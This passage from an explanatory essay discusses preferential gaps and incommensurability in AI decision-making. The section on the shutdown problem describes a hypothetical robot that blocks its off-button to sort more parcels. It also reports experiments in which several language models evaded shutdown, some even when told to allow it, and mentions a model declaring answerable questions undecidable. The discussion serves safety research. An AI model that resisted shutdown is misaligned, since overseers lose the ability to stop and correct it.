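| 0.6 | 62 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 51.2 |

Barcelona wins on the 0.4 model and Lisbon wins on the other two, so the system doesn't rank either city above the other. All three models rank Lisbon higher with the discount than without it. But Barcelona still beats the discounted trip on the 0.4 model, so the system doesn't rank those two options either. It therefore passes the small improvement test. Lisbon's value score would have to rise above 77 for it to beat Barcelona on all three models.

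The system can reject the resort, which a Pareto list would have to keep. The resort is the best of the four for value, so it is Pareto-optimal, but it ranks well below Lisbon in every model.

Ties are more of a problem, because two models that weight two objectives differently can both score a pair of options as equal only if the options are equal on each objective. The software would be indifferent between two identical trips, but never between different trips whose merits balance, like the shopper's two bundles of fruit. A defender can answer that such a balance is rare, and that a shopper with an exact exchange rate between apples and oranges needs only one model.

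For longer menus, the designers would also have to choose between maximality and E-admissibility.

### Where the set of models stops

A critic could ask why the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6. Lisbon and Barcelona tie at a weight of about 0.47, so if the lowest weight were 0.48, every model would rank Lisbon above Barcelona and the hard choice would disappear. The limits may be just as hard for designers to justify as a single exact weight. A philosopher can say that the boundary of the acceptable weights is vague, but a program needs a sharp boundary, the kind Broome found incredible.

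One reply is that a slightly misplaced boundary does less harm than a misplaced weight. The software will ask the traveller about some trips it could have just booked if the range is too wide, and book some it should have asked about if the range is too narrow, but with a single weight it would never ask at all. This reply is good when the error is small. But if designers leave out a whole family of reasonable weights, their system will mislead people just as a single weight would, and with more apparent authority.

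The software could also treat commensurability as a matter of degree and report the split among the models, for example two to one for Lisbon. With many models, a small shift in the boundary would change the report only slightly. The designers would still have to decide how many models to put in each part of the range.

Designers might instead use a wider range when a mistake would be more serious. That is sensible, but the range would then measure caution, not incommensurability. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, in which engineers consider many weights because they don't know the correct one, whereas in Wang's proposal there is no correct one. The two systems might make almost the same calculations, but better information should narrow the engineers' range and needn't narrow Wang's.

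The most promising reply is to learn the range from the people the system serves, but this is difficult with the usual data. Developers of language models often show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model on the results. But a traveller who picks Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice through. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a formal model of a person with several priorities to show how forced comparisons can misrepresent her when those priorities conflict.

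A survey could include a button for "I can't rank these", but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. They may not need to, because researchers could repeat the question with a small improvement to one option, then with a small improvement to the other, and look for people who would still take either. No complete and transitive ranking fits this pattern of answers, so Wang's claim that choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty is too strong when applied to gaps in preference. However, carelessness or a change of mind could produce the same answers, so researchers would have to ask many more questions than they do now.

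### What the machine does after finding a gap

Wang lists three things a system could do once it has identified a hard choice: hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference.

Handing the decision to a human works well for liver allocation policies, because policymakers have time to deliberate. It doesn't work for a car that has to brake within a second, and answering the car's questions all day would save a driver little effort compared with driving. Chang accepts that her approach has drawbacks, and told Cherwell that the fix would be expensive.

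Her version also has a less visible drawback, because people's answers change the algorithm. Suppose the traveller chooses Lisbon and the software responds by dropping its 0.4 model. It will then make some later choices for her that she would have found hard. If she chose Lisbon as a commitment to saving money, that may be what she wants. If she only picked it because she had to pick something, the software has recorded a priority she doesn't have. To tell the difference, it would have to ask her, and she may not know.

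Picking at random is quick, takes little computation, and is sometimes fair, but the system must then keep to its pick. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may hit it if it keeps choosing again at random. Wang worries that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. That matters only if machines can be accountable, which Wang calls a big "if". The company that decided to randomise is accountable in any case.

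A machine that could revise its own objectives would come closest to Sartre's student, who might remake himself by deciding to enlist. Wang knows of no technology that allows this. Some systems can modify their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. A system with more freedom might adopt priorities that its users reject, and its actions would be harder for them to explain. The benefit seems small by comparison. If users would accept either option, a random pick serves them as well as a preference the machine has given itself, unless they also want the machine to be able to answer for the choice.

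### Gaps as a safety feature

Some researchers want gaps in a machine's preferences, even where people have none, to make the machine easier to switch off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that these aims conflict for agents that meet six conditions, including transitivity and backward induction. Such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when someone does.

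Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and there is an even chance that its owner will shut it down at noon. It will have sorted 40 parcels by noon, or 100 by evening if it keeps running. It could reduce the chance of shutdown to one in ten by blocking the button early in the morning, which would take as long as sorting five parcels. If it cares only about the number of parcels, it compares these averages:

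- Leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70
- Blocking the button: 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 95 = 89

So it blocks the button.

Thornley proposes leaving a gap in the robot's preferences. The robot would prefer more parcels to fewer when it runs for the same length of time, but would have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. One extra parcel by evening would then give it no reason to avoid being shut down at noon, whereas it would if the robot were indifferent between the two outcomes.

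The gap alone doesn't stop the robot from blocking the button. On the set-of-weightings model, some weightings would favour long runs and others short ones, so the robot would have no preference between blocking the button and leaving it alone, and might do either. The design needs a further rule that compares the two actions separately for each length of run. Leaving the button alone means 40 parcels instead of 35 if the robot stops at noon, and 100 instead of 95 if it runs until evening. That is better in both cases, so the robot leaves the button alone. The rule forbids blocking the button only because doing so means fewer parcels for each length of run.

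Cullen and colleagues have tested the idea in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. Success in a gridworld can show that training is able to produce such a gap, but not that a far more capable system would keep it.

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. The parcel robot shows how this could happen. If a collision with a forklift also counts as ending the robot's run, the robot has no reason to give up even one parcel to avoid the collision. Its designers could specify that only the button counts, but they would then have to make sure that the robot reliably tells the two apart.

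Whether such a design is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how often agents resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models worked through mathematics problems and learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When instructed to allow it, o3 evaded shutdown in 2 per cent of trials, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad rightly says that one harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes, but it is also weak evidence that newer and more capable agents will comply.

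An agent can also be made to accept shutdown without gaps in its preferences. Thorstad's dog will drop something disgusting when told to, although it would rather eat it. Its preference seems to depend on whether anyone has asked. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use a similar idea in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, stopping is better if the person says "shut down", and carrying on is better if she tells the robot not to shut down. Obeying the instruction ranks strictly above everything else, so no number of parcels can outweigh it. The drawback is that the robot should then stop sorting parcels whenever doing so would even slightly reduce the risk of missing an instruction.

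The incomplete preferences in their title belong to the person, not the robot. The robot learns what she wants from her choices, and can act on its own or let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that it will always stay under her supervision if her choices are fully rational. If she makes mistakes, it will do so only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. If she has to choose between two things she can't rank, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will interpret the change as a mistake. A robot that is confident about what she wants and thinks she chooses badly has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her leave the pair unranked. Otherwise, the choices that Chang wants the robot to bring to her could make it less willing to consult her.

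## What language models do when values conflict

Today's language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might leave some options unranked. Nobody designed them to do so, but training on text and on people's judgements of their answers might have given them these preferential gaps. Researchers look for a model's preferences in its choices, and "preference" here means a pattern in those choices, without implying that the model wants anything.

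### What forced choices show

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, in both orders, and then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average value with random variation around it.

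Larger models chose the same outcome more often when the question changed form, and for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues take this decisiveness as a sign of emerging completeness, though they call it only a proxy. The proxy is weak because the models had no way to report a preferential gap, which Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge an agent could have, and a model with such a gap could still pick the same option every time.

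One of their examples comes close to a small improvement test. When they offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A". Their evidence is that their statistical model predicts the rest of the choices better when they average over both orders, which counts such answers as an even split.

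But if GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, then $3,001 should be enough for it to take the money. The steps in the example are far too large to test that. A gap from $1,500 to $8,000 would produce the same six answers, and so would uncertainty about whether the car was new or a wreck. The better predictions don't show that GPT-4o is indifferent either, because averaging would remove a habit of answering "A" whatever its cause.

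Some even splits may only reflect wording. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers to moral questions, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements don't hold up. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's overall ranking barely changed with the labels, the phrasing or the language. Both results could be right, because most pairs from a list of 500 outcomes are probably far apart in value. The overall ranking can therefore stay stable while the labels determine the model's answers on close pairs, which are the ones that matter here.

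### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise can explain language models' inconsistent choices. They gave seven freely downloadable models every pairing of 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, based on the Moral Machine experiment about self-driving cars, the model had to choose which of two people to sacrifice. In the other three, it chose the funnier joke, the larger city or the longer-lived isotope.

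Chawla and colleagues test whether a model's choices fit a single ranking with independent noise. If they do, a model that picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, must pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule badly. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The other models also broke the rule, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

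They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings, and that each answer follows one of them. The cause might be training on text by millions of people with incompatible values. Developers' methods could add to this. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of how it once trained its model Claude on a list of principles. The model judged its answers by one principle at a time, so the method did not specify which should take priority when principles conflicted.

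On the Moral Machine task, the estimated number of rankings needed to explain a model's answers ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For people's answers, pooled from many respondents, it was 2.6. Multiple rankings are consistent with the set-of-weightings model, but they also appear on factual tasks. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took 4.9 rankings, compared with only 2.4 for its moral choices. Cities have one correct order by population, so the extra rankings must come from guesswork or conflicting errors, and the same might be true of the moral ones.

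Having several rankings also differs from having a gap. The planner considers all her weightings at once and finds that they disagree about the reserve and the flats. A model that draws one ranking at random and follows it confidently is more like a committee whose members take turns deciding, because it never detects that its rankings disagree.

### When a model may answer "neither"

A few studies let models decline to choose. Buyl and colleagues examined two public collections of answer pairs that developers use to train models, in which people had marked the better answer. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. The researchers then asked several models which answer was better, and let them say that neither clearly was.

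When principles conflicted, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally favoured the answer that better supported democracy, human rights or respect for non-Western views. The models ranked 35 to 53 per cent of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the human annotators in the collection about avoiding harm, and 16 to 25 per cent in the other collection. These figures depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

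Buyl and colleagues count answers in which a model chose neither option as indifference and leave them out of their measures, though these answers would be the most useful for the present question. Wang adds that a conflict of principles doesn't show that the options are incommensurable. The principles of maximising apples and maximising oranges rank the shopper's two bundles of fruit differently even if she would be exactly as happy with either.

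Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when someone else's stated preferences leave a question open. For example, if a reader ranks three novels, her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have her favourite or the other two together. In comparisons of this kind, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle with the top item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

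The models did better on some tasks when the researchers offered them the answer "there is not enough information to decide". But when asked whether a person preferred one item to another, Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to give that answer even where her stated preferences implied a definite one. So offering "can't be ranked" as an answer in a study of values might lead models to report that options can't be ranked when they can. The experiment also concerns missing information rather than values, since the person may know which novels she wants even when the model can't tell.

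### A test for gaps

A better test would combine small improvements with a wider choice of answers. Suppose a model is advising a foundation that can fund either a hospice or a music school. Researchers would ask the question many times, varying the order, labels and phrasing. If the answers split evenly, the researchers would add one bed to the hospice and ask again, then remove the bed, add one piano to the school and ask once more. They would increase each improvement in steps until the model reliably chose the improved option. They would also repeat the comparison with more facts about both projects.

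| Cause of the even split | Effect of a small improvement to either option | Effect of more facts |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The model reliably takes the improved option | The split remains unless the facts favour one side |
| Uncertainty | The split may remain | The split should tend to disappear |
| Preferential gap | The split remains | The split may remain however much the model knows |
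| Sensitivity to wording | The answer still follows the order, label or phrasing | The answer still follows the order, label or phrasing |

The researchers would also have to check that the model can detect the improvements. Suppose it picks the hospice with the extra bed over the same hospice without it 98 per cent of the time, and picks the original hospice over the school half the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with independent noise, then by the rule that Chawla and colleagues use, it would pick the improved hospice over the school at least 98 per cent of the time. If it does so only 52 per cent of the time, no such ranking fits its choices. Researchers can therefore apply a statistical version of the small improvement argument to inconsistent choosers.

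The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues use is more flexible because it allows more random variation for some outcomes than for others. It could fit these numbers by making the school's value vary enormously, but then it would also predict that the choice between the school and the same school with another piano is close to a coin toss. The test therefore has to improve both options and compare each improved option with its original.

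Uncertainty is harder to rule out, because a model that lacks information about how much good hospices do could judge the bed an improvement and still be unsure how either version compares with the school. Giving the model more facts, or a chance to ask for them, should help distinguish uncertainty from a gap. According to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), existing tests of moral competence largely neglect whether models recognise that they need more information.

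In a separate round, the model could choose among five answers: the hospice, the school, "equally good", "unsure which is better" and "neither is better, and they are not equal". The results of Hosseini and colleagues show why this round needs controls, which should include identical options, options with a crucial fact missing, and pairs in which one option is clearly better. If a model also calls the clear cases unrankable, we can learn little from its answer about the hospice and the school.

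### Can behaviour settle it?

Wang would say that even this test can't show whether a model can identify options as incommensurable, because choices alone don't reveal incommensurability, which depends on conceptual and normative reflection. He also doubts that a language model chooses at all when asked to pick between Lisbon and Barcelona, since it only predicts what a decision-maker would say and has no interest in seafood or architecture. On his reading, no study has shown that a model can identify incommensurable options.

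He is right that a model's gap wouldn't show that the options themselves are incommensurable. But the extra bed can still distinguish a gap from indifference. The remaining difficulty is distinguishing a gap from uncertainty that no available fact removes. Regan and Parfit disagree about that distinction in the case of a fully informed person, so the difficulty isn't specific to machines. His doubt about role-play matters more for learning what a model values than for predicting what it will do with the foundation's money.

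People can also explain their choices, but a model's explanation may be less informative, because the model has probably read many discussions of Sartre's student and could repeat their conclusions. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Nature*, call for tests that try to break a model's apparent moral competence as well as tests that try to confirm it. May, one of the co-authors, and his colleagues want evidence of how and why a model responds as it does, according to UAB, his university. One such test for gaps would compare what a model says with what it chooses in unfamiliar cases. It would check whether the pairs the model calls unrankable are also the pairs in which small improvements don't settle its choice. Without that connection, calling a pair unrankable wouldn't tell us anything about how the model chooses.

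Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside models, training simple predictors to read an outcome's value from a model's internal activity. The predictors became more accurate as models grew. But the researchers assigned each outcome one average value, so their method would have ranked outcomes even where the model had no ranking. To find such cases, researchers would have to test whether several values per outcome predict the model's choices better than one does.

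### Keeping a view back

A model that won't say whether abortion is wrong may be following instructions. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for its models, likewise calls for the strongest case for each significant position on contested questions, but it calls for a plain answer on whether slavery is wrong.

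These rules govern what a model tells a user, who may reasonably want to make up her own mind. They don't require the model to leave the options unranked. A model could say "There are good arguments on both sides" whether it firmly ranked one option above the other, judged them equal, or had no ranking of them, just as an adviser with a definite opinion might give Sartre's reply to his student.

Forced choices can suggest a ranking that a model denies having. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they say it may deny such preferences if asked outright. GPT-4o may be concealing a preference, or the ranking may come from the method. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the value of each country's lives, which assumes that an exact exchange rate exists, so they would have obtained a ranking even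 if GPT-4o had none between some of these outcomes.

The opposite also happens, when a model gives a definite answer that could change if it were asked again. As Chawla and colleagues point out, each user sees only one answer. If a model's answers split evenly between the hospice and the school, one foundation may get a confident case for the hospice while another, with the same projects and budget, gets an equally confident case for the school. Neither would know that the model could have recommended the other project.

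To test whether a model is withholding a ranking or doesn't have one, researchers could ask for its opinion in one conversation and have it allocate the foundation's money in another. If it declines to say which project is better but funds the hospice every time, however the question is worded and even when the school gets another piano, it probably has a ranking that it isn't sharing. If its allocations vary and small improvements to one project don't make them consistent, its refusal to name a better project may be accurate. A foundation seeking advice could press the model for its reasons in the first case, but would have to decide for itself in the second.
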